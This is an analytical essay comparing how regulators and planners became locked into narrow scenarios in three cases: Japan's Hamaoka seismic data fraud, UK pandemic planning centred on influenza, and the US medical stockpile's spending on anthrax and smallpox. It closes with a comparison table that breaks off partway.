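In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the industry ministry. Severe-accident measures became compulsory, and reactors had to pass a new review before restarting. The NRA has been willing to challenge companies. The Mainichi's *Japanese nuclear power firm inspected following mass data alterations* (2020) reports that the regulator halted a review of the Tsuruga plant after finding 80 alterations and deletions in geological documents. In 2024 the NRA refused to let the reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

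The Hamaoka plant was a harder test. It stands on the coast of Shizuoka Prefecture, south-west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut it down at the government's request in 2011. Chubu later applied to restart two reactors and had to estimate the strongest shaking they might face. In September 2023 the NRA accepted a figure of 1,200 gal, which it judged "generally appropriate", according to minutes published by the prefecture (Shizuoka Prefecture, 2024).

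In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that Chubu might have used different data from those it had presented, according to TerraDaily. The NRA investigated and suspended its review in late December. Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) reports that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, publicly called the conduct a "fabrication" in January 2026.

Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that Chubu's staff manipulated the data by first choosing the seismic wave they wanted and then selecting 19 others that made it look closest to the average. Chubu had said that it calculated 20 possible sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chose the one closest to the average as the "representative wave".

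The method Chubu described limits a company's freedom only if staff generate all 20 waves before they choose one. If they choose first, they can keep generating waves until they have 19 others that suit their choice. The final 20 would look much the same either way, so a reviewer would need to see the discarded calculations or run new ones to tell the difference.

In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices, such as false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). It may have started earlier. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites an unnamed source who linked it to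 a 2009 earthquake that partly exceeded the design limits of another Hamaoka reactor.

The committee did not directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation. But according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. Both men resigned, and Chubu withdrew its applications but plans to apply again.

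In October 2026 Chubu announced that it would record a special loss of 380 billion yen over the scandal (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). In November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, have reported that the NRA's secretariat has since placed the violation in the most serious of its four categories and that a penalty is expected by the end of the year (Zhang, *Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"*, 2026).

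### What independence changed

Hamaoka is not a case of entrenchment at the NRA, because the regulator did not have the contrary evidence when it accepted the estimate. Once it had that evidence, it behaved very differently from NISA, which had helped companies justify leaving a danger out of their plans. The NRA stopped a restart that the government's energy policy favoured. It also inspected Chubu's headquarters and began checking other nuclear companies for similar misconduct, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE (2026).

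But independence did not give the NRA its own data. Its review of the earthquake estimate lasted about nine years, and the fraud came to light only because of the whistleblower. *Reading the Investigation Report on the Hamaoka Misconduct*, a software engineer's blog post (Wakasugi, 2026), reports that the causes the committee identified included institutional factors that made misconduct hard to detect. It also notes that internal controls failed because the work was so specialised. Chubu's senior managers did not understand the review well, so the NRA could not count on them to catch the problem.

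The committee's report also raised questions about the review. J-CAST News' *Chubu Electric Seismic Data Scandal* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the NRA had demanded too much or the engineers had lost their ethical standards. A slow and demanding review can increase the temptation to cheat, but it does not excuse hiding how a calculation was done, because a company that thinks the requirements are excessive can challenge them openly.

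At a parliamentary hearing on 24 November 2026, Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, urged the NRA to run its own analyses. He said the committee's report showed that Chubu had feared this more than anything else, and that such analyses would have prevented some of the misconduct. Yamanaka refused, saying the NRA was instead considering whether to require companies to keep important data traceable, according to *Regulator Urged to Run Its Own Analysis* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

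The NRA would need more specialists to repeat every calculation for every reactor under review. It could instead repeat a few without telling companies in advance which ones, so that anyone who falsified a result would risk discovery. Traceable records would be cheaper and could help inspectors find discarded calculations, but the company would still keep the records. That would have been a serious weakness at Hamaoka, where the NRA's secretariat found that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

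## UK pandemic planning: risk scores and exercises built on influenza

Japan's nuclear drills left out severe accidents, whereas British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people, and concluded that the country would not cope. They were still not ready for Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus rather than an influenza virus.

The fullest account comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had legal powers to demand documents and testimony. Its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Few people thought so beforehand, and in 2019 an international index of health security ranked the UK second in the world.

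### How one scenario steered the planning

Every few years the UK government assessed the emergencies that might strike the country. For each group of risks, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to be severe but plausible, and scored its likelihood and impact. In 2019 they excluded anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or two. They intended each scenario as an example to plan against, but as early as 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, recorded unease that people might read it as a forecast.

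Before Covid-19, the assessments had only two scenarios for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and a new infectious disease. Officials modelled the second on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. SARS spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003, but the UK had only one confirmed case. Hallett gives the 2019 figures for both scenarios.

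| | Influenza pandemic | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| People ill | 32.8 million (half the population) | 2,000 |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Assumed response | None | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The last row matters as much as the death tolls. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza figures because they thought their effects were too hard to predict. For the new disease, they assumed that contact tracing and other infection control would work. Neither scenario covered a new disease that spread too widely for a small team of tracers to contain but that a much larger effort might still slow.

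Covid-19 was such a disease. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). That is about a thousand times the death toll in the SARS-based scenario, despite lockdowns.

The two scenarios led to separate preparations. Influenza had a national strategy, while for dangerous new diseases the health service in England had a programme for small numbers of patients, including four two-bed centres for airborne infections. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, planned for a few hundred cases and never expected to carry out mass testing or tracing. Hallett received no adequate explanation for the gap between the two sets of preparations.

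In 2013 the scientists whose advice informed the SARS-based scenario called a new outbreak probable but said they could not estimate its impact. The health department still used SARS as its only model. From 2008 to 2019 the risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for SARS and a related disease.

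### A strategy for coping with deaths

In November 2011 the health department published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, the only UK-wide strategy for a pandemic. The department assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if no treatment worked. It considered a new virus almost certainly impossible to contain, so it planned mainly for the consequences, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. The strategy recommended hygiene and staying at home when ill, but the department expected people to comply voluntarily. The strategy did not discuss suppression, which means restricting contact enough to make an epidemic shrink.

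Officials expected the strategy to work for other diseases, a view summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They were partly right, because any severe respiratory pandemic requires hospital beds, staff and protective equipment. A draft influenza law was also the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although the UK government concedes that the draft did not contain all the powers needed. But slowing a virus for which there is no vaccine may require testing, tracing and isolation on a huge scale, and the 2011 strategy predicted that attempts to slow the spread would achieve little.

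Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. If he was right, the UK would have struggled to slow a severe influenza pandemic too. Hancock had an interest in criticising a strategy he had inherited, and he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised a similar problem in October 2013, when he told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to plan for handling emergencies but less consistently to prevent them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014.

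### Reassurance from a mild pandemic

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010 made the influenza plans look better than they were. The illness was mild for most people, and many stockpiles of vaccine and protective equipment were not needed. Hine judged the response proportionate and effective, but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett concluded that the experience had given governments a false sense of security. Seven years later, participants in a major influenza exercise were still relying on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

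A mild pandemic is a weak test of a plan, because even a poor plan can be enough. SARS did not test the UK's ability to handle a large outbreak either, because the country had only one case. But other countries had large outbreaks, and in 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary home isolation had controlled SARS without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. SARS was easier to contain than Covid-19, which people can spread before they have symptoms, but the report was a reason to study these measures at a larger scale.

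### Exercise Alice and its 12 actions

In February 2016, health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three hospital patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory and whether hotels could house exposed people.

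The exercise produced 12 actions, which included developing a test for the virus, with a plan to increase testing capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was supposed to allocate the actions but never did. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that it had partly carried out some of them. It did not complete the South Korea paper or the quarantine plan.

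The department's board recognised in September 2016 that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would be very difficult. But the department suspended a project on quarantine in East Asia to prioritise other work, and had not resumed it by 2020. Local councils could not fill the gap, because their representative association first heard of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022.

Alice therefore gave the department evidence from outside its influenza scenario almost four years before Covid-19. A large testing system would have been expensive, but the department could have produced a briefing paper and a cost comparison at little expense. However, participants in the exercise had to consider only 650 contacts, so they had little reason to ask how they would handle 650,000.

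### Exercise Cygnus and the board that followed

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

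During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials later wrote new procedures for such decisions. The main conclusion of Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) was that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The report also recorded that some organisations planned in isolation and that participants did not understand what a pandemic on this scale could do. The national plan was spread across the 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents.

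In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed the danger. According to Hallett, it agreed to consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. It also asked for scenarios for pandemics with different characteristics, and for work on more radical ways to limit transmission. The next month, at the committee's request, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. The board's work plan covered hospital triage, social care, the management of deaths, staff absence and emergency legislation, but it left out the stay-at-home proposal, the scenarios and the work on limiting transmission.

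The board was also slow. It was supposed to finish by early 2018, but in August 2017 a senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when many civil servants were preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Brexit explains only some of the delay, because the work was already behind schedule.

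### How a harsh result can strengthen a scenario

The scenario limited what Cygnus could test, although the failures it found were reported honestly. Because the exercise began in week seven of the imagined pandemic, participants had no chance to trace the first cases or try to stop the virus spreading. They could find out only how well hospitals, care homes and mortuaries would cope once the virus was everywhere.

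The follow-up then focused the work even more on influenza. Officials turned the failures into tasks for a board named for influenza, and tracked progress by listing which lessons were complete. The board could have completed all 22 without anyone finding out whether the UK could trace a million contacts. The backlog also occupied people who might have planned for other kinds of pandemic.

A harsh result can also be reassuring, because it makes the exercise look credible, and a programme to fix the failures makes the problem look manageable. Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that learning about Cygnus and the board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". Four months after his appointment, the board stopped meeting for a year.

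The exercise's narrow design was not the only cause. After Cygnus, ministers asked for varied scenarios and ways to limit transmission. Officials then left these requests out of the work plan. An exercise can therefore lead people to doubt a scenario, but the doubt achieves little if the follow-up addresses only the failures found within that scenario.

Alice simulated an outbreak small enough to contain, and Cygnus simulated one that was past containment. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations simulated a new disease spreading from the first stage to the second, so nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England had compared the two exercises and asked how the UK might slow such a disease.

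A better exercise would begin with the first cases, allow containment to fail, and make participants deal with the results of their earlier choices. Hallett recommended that outside experts challenge the planning of future exercises. This could help because people who write a plan tend to test it against the situations they wrote it for.

### Whether groupthink explains it

Many witnesses blamed groupthink, in which members of a group settle on the same ideas and stop challenging them. These witnesses included the former prime minister David Cameron, Hunt, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Hallett thought groupthink was part of the explanation. She found that the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved governments had wrongly agreed that the UK was well prepared and that preparing for influenza would be enough. She also found that they had given too little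 thought to measures for slowing a pandemic.

In their evidence, Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, rejected the idea that groupthink had harmed the UK's preparations. Hallett herself noted that the word describes an outcome but does not explain how it came about.

The scientific advisers said that the government largely decided what they discussed. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said that tasks from ministers and officials filled its agendas and left no time for the unexpected. She had assumed that other groups were covering other matters. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the health department had never asked the committee to consider pandemics other than influenza.

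Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of Barclay's group, defended this way of working, saying that an advisory committee should keep to the questions it receives. Whitty thought committees should spend about a fifth of their time on matters the government had not asked about. Whitty's approach is better suited to finding a scenario that planners have missed, since officials who have overlooked a danger are unlikely to commission advice on it.

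This evidence suggests that narrow questions did more harm than groupthink. Some people did disagree. Walport complained repeatedly about the neglect of prevention, and ministers asked for different scenarios in 2017, but officials did not act on these points. Groupthink is also a convenient explanation for former ministers, because it spreads the blame.

### The planners' defence

Influenza was a sensible first choice. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett agrees that it was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. A government that could prepare for only one kind of pandemic should probably have chosen influenza.

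Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments. She told the inquiry that the unit did not realistically have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Its approach was to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency. This is a reasonable argument against writing dozens of plans, but a single additional scenario, a pandemic of a new respiratory disease, would have exposed the gap. The approach also depended on having capabilities to adapt, and the government had to build mass testing and tracing almost from nothing in 2020.

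Whitty only "half" agreed that planners had neglected prevention. He accepted that they had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but he thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. He has a point, because containment can fail even in a well-prepared country, and hospitals then need a plan for large numbers of patients. The 2011 strategy was inadequate because it offered little beyond such a plan.

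Hallett disagreed with the several witnesses and departments that called Covid-19 a "black swan", a disaster that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She said SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. In 2018 the World Health Organization had both on its list of diseases in urgent need of research, along with "Disease X", its name for an unknown future threat. The length of the lockdowns was harder to foresee. George Osborne, a former finance minister, said he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for people to stay at home for months.

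It is hard to say how much the outcome would have changed with better planning. South Korea and Taiwan drew on their experience of MERS and SARS to respond quickly, but a larger outbreak in the UK might still have overwhelmed contact tracers. UK planning meets the test for entrenchment more clearly on containment than on the choice of influenza. Officials had good reasons to put influenza first, but they had been warned for years that they needed ways to slow the spread of other diseases, and at least the first steps were cheap.

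### A new strategy and a familiar number

The UK government added broader pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022 but did not replace the 2011 strategy until 25 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown. The new strategy covers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The government now aims to contain the first cases of a new disease. It promises a contact-tracing service that can expand in any pandemic and, by March 2027, a draft law that could apply to any pandemic disease. It has also revised its targets for protective equipment stocks to allow for a range of diseases and for spread by people without symptoms.

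However, the headline scenario has changed little since 2019. The strategy cites the pandemic scenario in the 2025 National Risk Register, in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and 840,000 die. In the 2019 influenza scenario, half the population also fell ill and 820,000 died. Population growth alone could account for the extra 20,000 deaths.

The label has changed from influenza to an "unmitigated respiratory pandemic", which is an improvement because it covers coronaviruses and makes clear that the figure assumes no countermeasures. Hospitals also have good reason to prepare for a very severe case. But planners can't use the figure to estimate how many lives a given amount of testing or tracing would save. They need scenarios with different diseases and responses for that, which is why Hallett recommended moving away from relying on a single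 worst case.

The health department also put respiratory disease first, drafting a respiratory plan that it was due to adapt for the other four routes of transmission during 2026. That order is reasonable, because respiratory infections remain the most likely cause of a pandemic. But the other routes will need some different measures. Mosquito-borne infections may require insect control, for example, and some oral infections require action on food or water.

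Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, departed further from past practice. In a statement published on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that tracks parliamentary business, the government called it the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. According to a later statement to the UK Parliament, its scenario was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

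On three main days, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease without immediate access to vaccines or treatments, so they faced the early decisions that Cygnus had left out. But officials also used the exercise to test the draft respiratory plan, and it is unclear how much they learned about the other routes. Early findings included confusion over who makes decisions, particularly for local organisations, and a need for diagnostic tests that cover more families of disease.

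Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Live participation in the first three phases of Exercise Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, the health minister Ashley Dalton (2025) said in *Disease Control*, a written parliamentary answer. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a record of a House of Lords debate.

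The government promised the full report by winter 2026, and it is unclear whether it had been published by early December. Even if the report is on time, participating organisations will have waited about a year for the full findings on the first three phases.

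## The US medical stockpile: money tied to anthrax and smallpox

The founding scenario shaped risk scores and exercises in the UK, and in the US it also shaped what the government bought. The Strategic National Stockpile is a federal reserve of drugs, vaccines and equipment for emergencies. In December 2019, just before Covid-19 spread, it held 12.6 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that protect medical staff from airborne particles. Officials later set a goal of 300 million, enough for 90 days. They had known since 2009 that the reserve was short of protective equipment, but most of the purchasing money went on anthrax and smallpox.

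### How biological attack came first

Congress first paid for a stockpile in 1998, and the health department set it up the next year to respond to biological or chemical attacks. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to members of Congress and the media, and five people died. The government then began buying large amounts of medicine for anthrax and smallpox. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but people can die from breathing in its spores. The last known outbreak of smallpox ended in the 1970s, so most people now have no immunity to it and would be vulnerable to a deliberate release.

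Officials also set a target of 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021) traced this number to a meeting in the months after the anthrax letters. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefence adviser to President George W. Bush, recalled that somebody there could not imagine an attack on more than three cities at once. The group estimated that three big cities had a total of 25 million people and allowed three doses per person. They meant the resulting figure as a rough starting point.

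Companies had little reason to develop medicines for diseases that almost nobody catches, so in 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act. The government offered to buy such medicines through a programme worth $5.6 billion, according to *Emergent (Bioport) Tries Add-On for Its Anthrax Vaccine* (2007). The Secretary of Homeland Security first decides whether a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent is a "material threat", meaning one that could affect national security. Officials can spend BioShield money only on agents that the Secretary has judged to be material threats. For those agents, the health secretary assesses what the agent would do to the public and which medicines the country needs. Officials can then sign contracts to develop and buy those medicines, sometimes before the medicines regulator has approved them.

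The first BioShield contract offered VaxGen, a California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, according to The New York Sun's *Government Buys Anthrax Vaccine Under New Stockpile Program*. VaxGen had never brought a product to market, and the government cancelled the contract in late 2006. That left Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company that had lobbied hard against VaxGen, with the only licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax.

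### How expiry turns a purchase into a standing cost

From then on, the anthrax budget largely sustained itself. The threat justified a stock of a certain size, and only Emergent had a licence to supply it. Because the doses expired, officials had to keep buying replacements to maintain the stock, which used up money before anyone considered a new product. Emergent depended on these orders, so it had good reason to fight any cut.

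A calculation with invented numbers shows how much expiry matters. Suppose an agency uses a one-off grant of $1 billion to buy 40 million doses at $25 each, and each dose lasts four years. To keep 40 million usable doses, it has to replace an average of 10 million a year:

40 million × $25 ÷ 4 = $250 million a year

If the agency's regular budget is $500 million, it spends half of that each year replacing doses that expire. After eight years it has spent another $2 billion and still owns 40 million doses. If it skips a year's order, the stock shrinks by a quarter, and critics can say that the country has become less safe. If doses lasted five years, the agency could maintain the same stock for $200 million a year.

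The anthrax vaccine can be stored for four years, and a smallpox antiviral pill for seven. The government has tried to extend these periods. Its 2007 contract with Emergent offered an extra $34 million if regulators agreed to extend BioThrax's shelf life from three years to four, according to Defense Daily. But it kept ordering more. The 2007 contract was worth $400 million for 18.75 million doses, and a 2011 contract was worth up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*).

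### What the government bought

*Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by the congressional auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the health department committed about $4.8 billion to stockpile purchases in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, not counting Covid-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that was for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1 percent, was for protective equipment. Four anthrax and smallpox products from a single manufacturer cost $1.7 billion, and officials had given them priority partly to keep production going.

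Some of these products have other uses. Certain anthrax drugs also treat plague and tularaemia, and officials sent out smallpox vaccine during the 2022 monkeypox outbreak. But stockpile officials told GAO that for many years they had spent much of their budget maintaining existing stocks, which left little for new products that experts recommended.

The New York Times put Emergent's share of the stockpile's budget at "nearly half". Later reports disagree about this finding, and Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* gives both "more than half" and "nearly half". The Times estimated that Emergent's anthrax vaccine took more than 40 percent of a budget that averaged $560 million from 2010 to 2018, which is at least $224 million a year. It based the estimate on federal documents and company disclosures because the government and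 Emergent keep many contract details secret. The estimate is compatible with GAO's three-quarters, which covers anthrax and smallpox products from every manufacturer and leaves out costs such as storage and staff.

The law earmarked only part of this money. BioShield supplied $1.5 billion of the $4.8 billion, and another $477 million came from Ebola relief. The remaining $2.7 billion came from the stockpile's regular budget, which officials could also spend on other emergencies, and several of them tried to do so.

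### Attempts to buy less anthrax vaccine

Antibiotics are the main defence against anthrax. In 2007 the consultancy I.E.M., which health officials had hired to study a large outdoor attack, calculated that prompt antibiotics would probably prevent more than 80 percent of serious illnesses. Adding the vaccine would prevent only another 4 percent. I.E.M. updated its work until 2016 and got similar results, although Emergent told The New York Times that the analysis did not reflect all the research.

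After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, a government review concluded that the country could not afford to spend so much on one threat. It recommended products with several uses, such as ventilators, diagnostic tests and reusable masks. In 2013 a team of health and homeland security officials found that a smaller stock of the anthrax vaccine BioThrax would still cover a range of plausible attacks. In 2015 the stockpile's managers recommended buying less of it and using the savings elsewhere. A Senate committee encouraged them to maintain their planned purchases, and the government bought $300 million worth of the vaccine.

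In June 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then ran the stockpile, announced it would cut its order from about nine million doses a year to six million. Emergent warned officials that it might have to close factories and stop supplying some products. In response, the agency that develops new medicines for the stockpile paid for an extra $100 million order. BioCentury's *Emergent BioSolutions, HHS infectious news* confirms that this order was separate from a $911 million contract with the CDC. A year later Emergent spent about $200 million in cash on two more products with established sales to the stockpile. Rick Bright, a health official involved in the rescue, said he and others felt used. Emergent said the acquisitions did not mean it had been better off than it claimed.

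Emergent's lobbying, which averaged $3 million a year from 2010, doesn't fully explain why anthrax spending was hard to cut. Nicole Lurie, who led the group that advised on purchases under President Barack Obama, said cutting it was risky for Democrats while Republicans accused them of being soft on terrorism. Thomas Frieden, then head of the CDC, said it was very hard to resist the charge of leaving the country unprotected. A named threat helps a supplier politically because a cut sounds like ignoring that threat, even if officials only want a smaller stock.

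Robert Kadlec, who oversaw the stockpile under President Donald Trump, had once been a paid consultant to Emergent. He also told The New York Times that he could have bought more masks and ventilators if he had spent less on replacing anthrax products. In 2019 he nevertheless chose Emergent's newer vaccine, and the government stopped funding its competitors. He defended the choice by saying that the new vaccine needed two doses instead of three, which would free money for other things.

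This meets the test for entrenchment, at least for the amount of anthrax vaccine. Officials had the evidence years before Covid-19 and could have acted on it by ordering less.

### Why nobody replaced the masks

The stockpile once held far more masks. In 2006 Congress provided extra money for 104 million N95s to prepare for an influenza pandemic, according to a Bloomberg News report quoted by TheBlaze. ProPublica reported that officials sent out more than 85 million during the 2009 pandemic. An industry group urged the government to restock in 2009, and an association of state health officials did the same in 2010, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*.

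Part of the problem was that one-off funding had paid for the masks. The Obama administration asked for $655 million in 2011 to help replenish the stockpile, but by 2013 its regular budget was only $522 million. Greg Burel, the stockpile's former director, said in CBS News' *Largest U.S. stockpile of medical supplies is "very stressed," former director says* that it never received money to replace the masks. Congress was only partly responsible, because in most years after 2009 it gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration requested.

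Officials also ranked masks below medicines they could not buy elsewhere. An Obama-era administrator told CBS News that the government had focused on developing new types of mask because it expected it could buy existing ones quickly in a crisis (*Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year*). In 2015 officials approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95s, but only with money left over from higher priorities, and there was none. Kadlec asked the White House budget office for more money as early as 2018. The office refused, and he was unwilling to cut anthrax vaccine to pay for masks.

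It makes sense to stockpile products that nobody else sells, but masks can also be hard to buy in a pandemic, when every hospital wants them at the same time. The 2009 outbreak had already caused a national mask shortage and a backlog of orders that lasted two to three years, so officials had good reason to doubt that they could buy masks quickly.

The 2015 plan would still have left the stockpile well short of the later goal of 300 million. It was meant to cover the shortage while American factories increased production, and even a partial reserve would have given hospitals some time.

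Masks expire too, but hospitals use them every day, so the stockpile could in principle sell its masks before they expired and buy new ones. Officials told GAO in 2022 that they had no legal authority to sell stock and had asked for a change in the law.

### The case for a guaranteed buyer

Emergent's defenders have a strong argument about supply. The US government is the main customer for many of these products, and manufacturers might stop making them without its orders. VaxGen had spent about $175 million of its own money when it lost its contract, and the Federation of American Scientists argued that this kind of risk was why no large drug company had bid. Stockpile officials keep their recommended quantities stable because companies need predictable orders. Richard Hatchett, a health adviser to Obama, called the anthrax vaccine "an extraordinary burden" on the budget, but he also said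 that a sole customer needs its sole supplier to stay in business.

The threat is also real, as Frieden said even though he wanted to buy less vaccine. The stock works like insurance, so years without an attack do not prove that it was a waste. The budget could also grow. Emergent argued that the government should spend more on the full range of threats instead of choosing between them.

These reasons justify having a supplier and some vaccine, but they don't determine how much to buy. The government could store fewer doses and pay a company to keep a factory ready. In the 2016 rescue, it instead paid Emergent for more BioThrax just after the CDC had decided to order less. Congress could also have expanded the budget, but until it did, each dose bought left less money for masks.

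### Whether the priorities have moved

Covid-19 brought another round of emergency money. The health department committed about $5.5 billion to ventilators and protective equipment for the stockpile in 2020 and 2021, and by February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s. As after 2006, one-off funding had bought supplies that would need more money later to maintain.

The latest federal plan appears to put pandemics first. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July by ASPR, the agency that now runs the stockpile, estimates that the country needs to spend $66.9 billion on medical defences in fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Pandemic influenza accounts for $15.65 billion, more than any other single threat, compared with $2.26 billion for smallpox and $1.40 billion for anthrax.

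However, only the 2025 figures are money Congress had approved. The 2026 figures are the president's request, and the 2027 to 2029 figures are the agencies' own estimates of need, made without regard to competing priorities. About 93 percent of the influenza money is in those last three years. Most of it would go to developing vaccines and treatments and maintaining factories, so the stockpile's own purchases follow a very different pattern.

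| Stockpile purchases, $ million | 2025 (approved) | 2026 (requested) | 2027 (estimated need) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 164 | 107 | 329 |
| Smallpox | 118 | 109 | 348 |
| Pandemic influenza | 24 | 0 | 186 |

Even in the agencies' estimate for 2027, the stockpile would spend less on influenza than on either anthrax or smallpox.

Some of the change already shows in spending. Across all the agencies in the plan, influenza received about $640 million in 2025, more than the roughly $500 million for anthrax and smallpox combined. The stockpile's spending on anthrax vaccine has fallen to $30 million a year, a small fraction of the amount The New York Times found for the 2010s. Most of its anthrax money in 2025 went to antibiotics, which I.E.M. had found far more useful. So the government has moved away from its old anthrax vaccine target but has not yet turned the stockpile towards pandemics.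 The large increase for influenza is still only planned, and the 2026 request would cut influenza spending to about $500 million.

The law also still requires a material threat finding before BioShield money can be spent. Influenza has separate funding, but the plan assigns all its coronavirus money to research at the National Institutes of Health and none to purchases. Work on defences against many threats at once could help with a new coronavirus, but most of that money also depends on the estimates for later years.

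Replacing expired products will put more pressure on the budget. ASPR estimates that replacing products first bought through BioShield will cost $947 million in 2029, up from $126 million in 2025. The stockpile's entire budget in 2025 was $980 million. Its managers plan to prioritize products with no commercial market and to help states build their own reserves. Masks have no separate line in the stockpile's budget, though broader categories may include them. If states do not buy enough masks, hospitals could again have to find them during a pandemic.

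## What the four cases share and where they differ

No single mechanism explains all four cases equally well. In the table, "documented" means dated records or an official inquiry show the mechanism at work. "Partial" means it appeared in a weaker form or explains only a little of the case. "Not shown" means the known records contain no good evidence of it, though it may still have existed.

| Mechanism | Three Mile Island | Fukushima | UK pandemic planning | US medical stockpile |
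|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-dependence | Partial: the NRC relied on company records but had its own warnings | Documented: the regulator asked companies to justify ignoring blackouts | Not shown: no dominant industry | Partial: sole buyer and sole vaccine supplier needed each other |
| Scenario-bound tests | Documented: quality checks left out the relief valve | Documented: national drills excluded severe accidents | Documented: no exercise covered a new disease escaping containment | Partial: the vaccine target assumed an attack on three cities |
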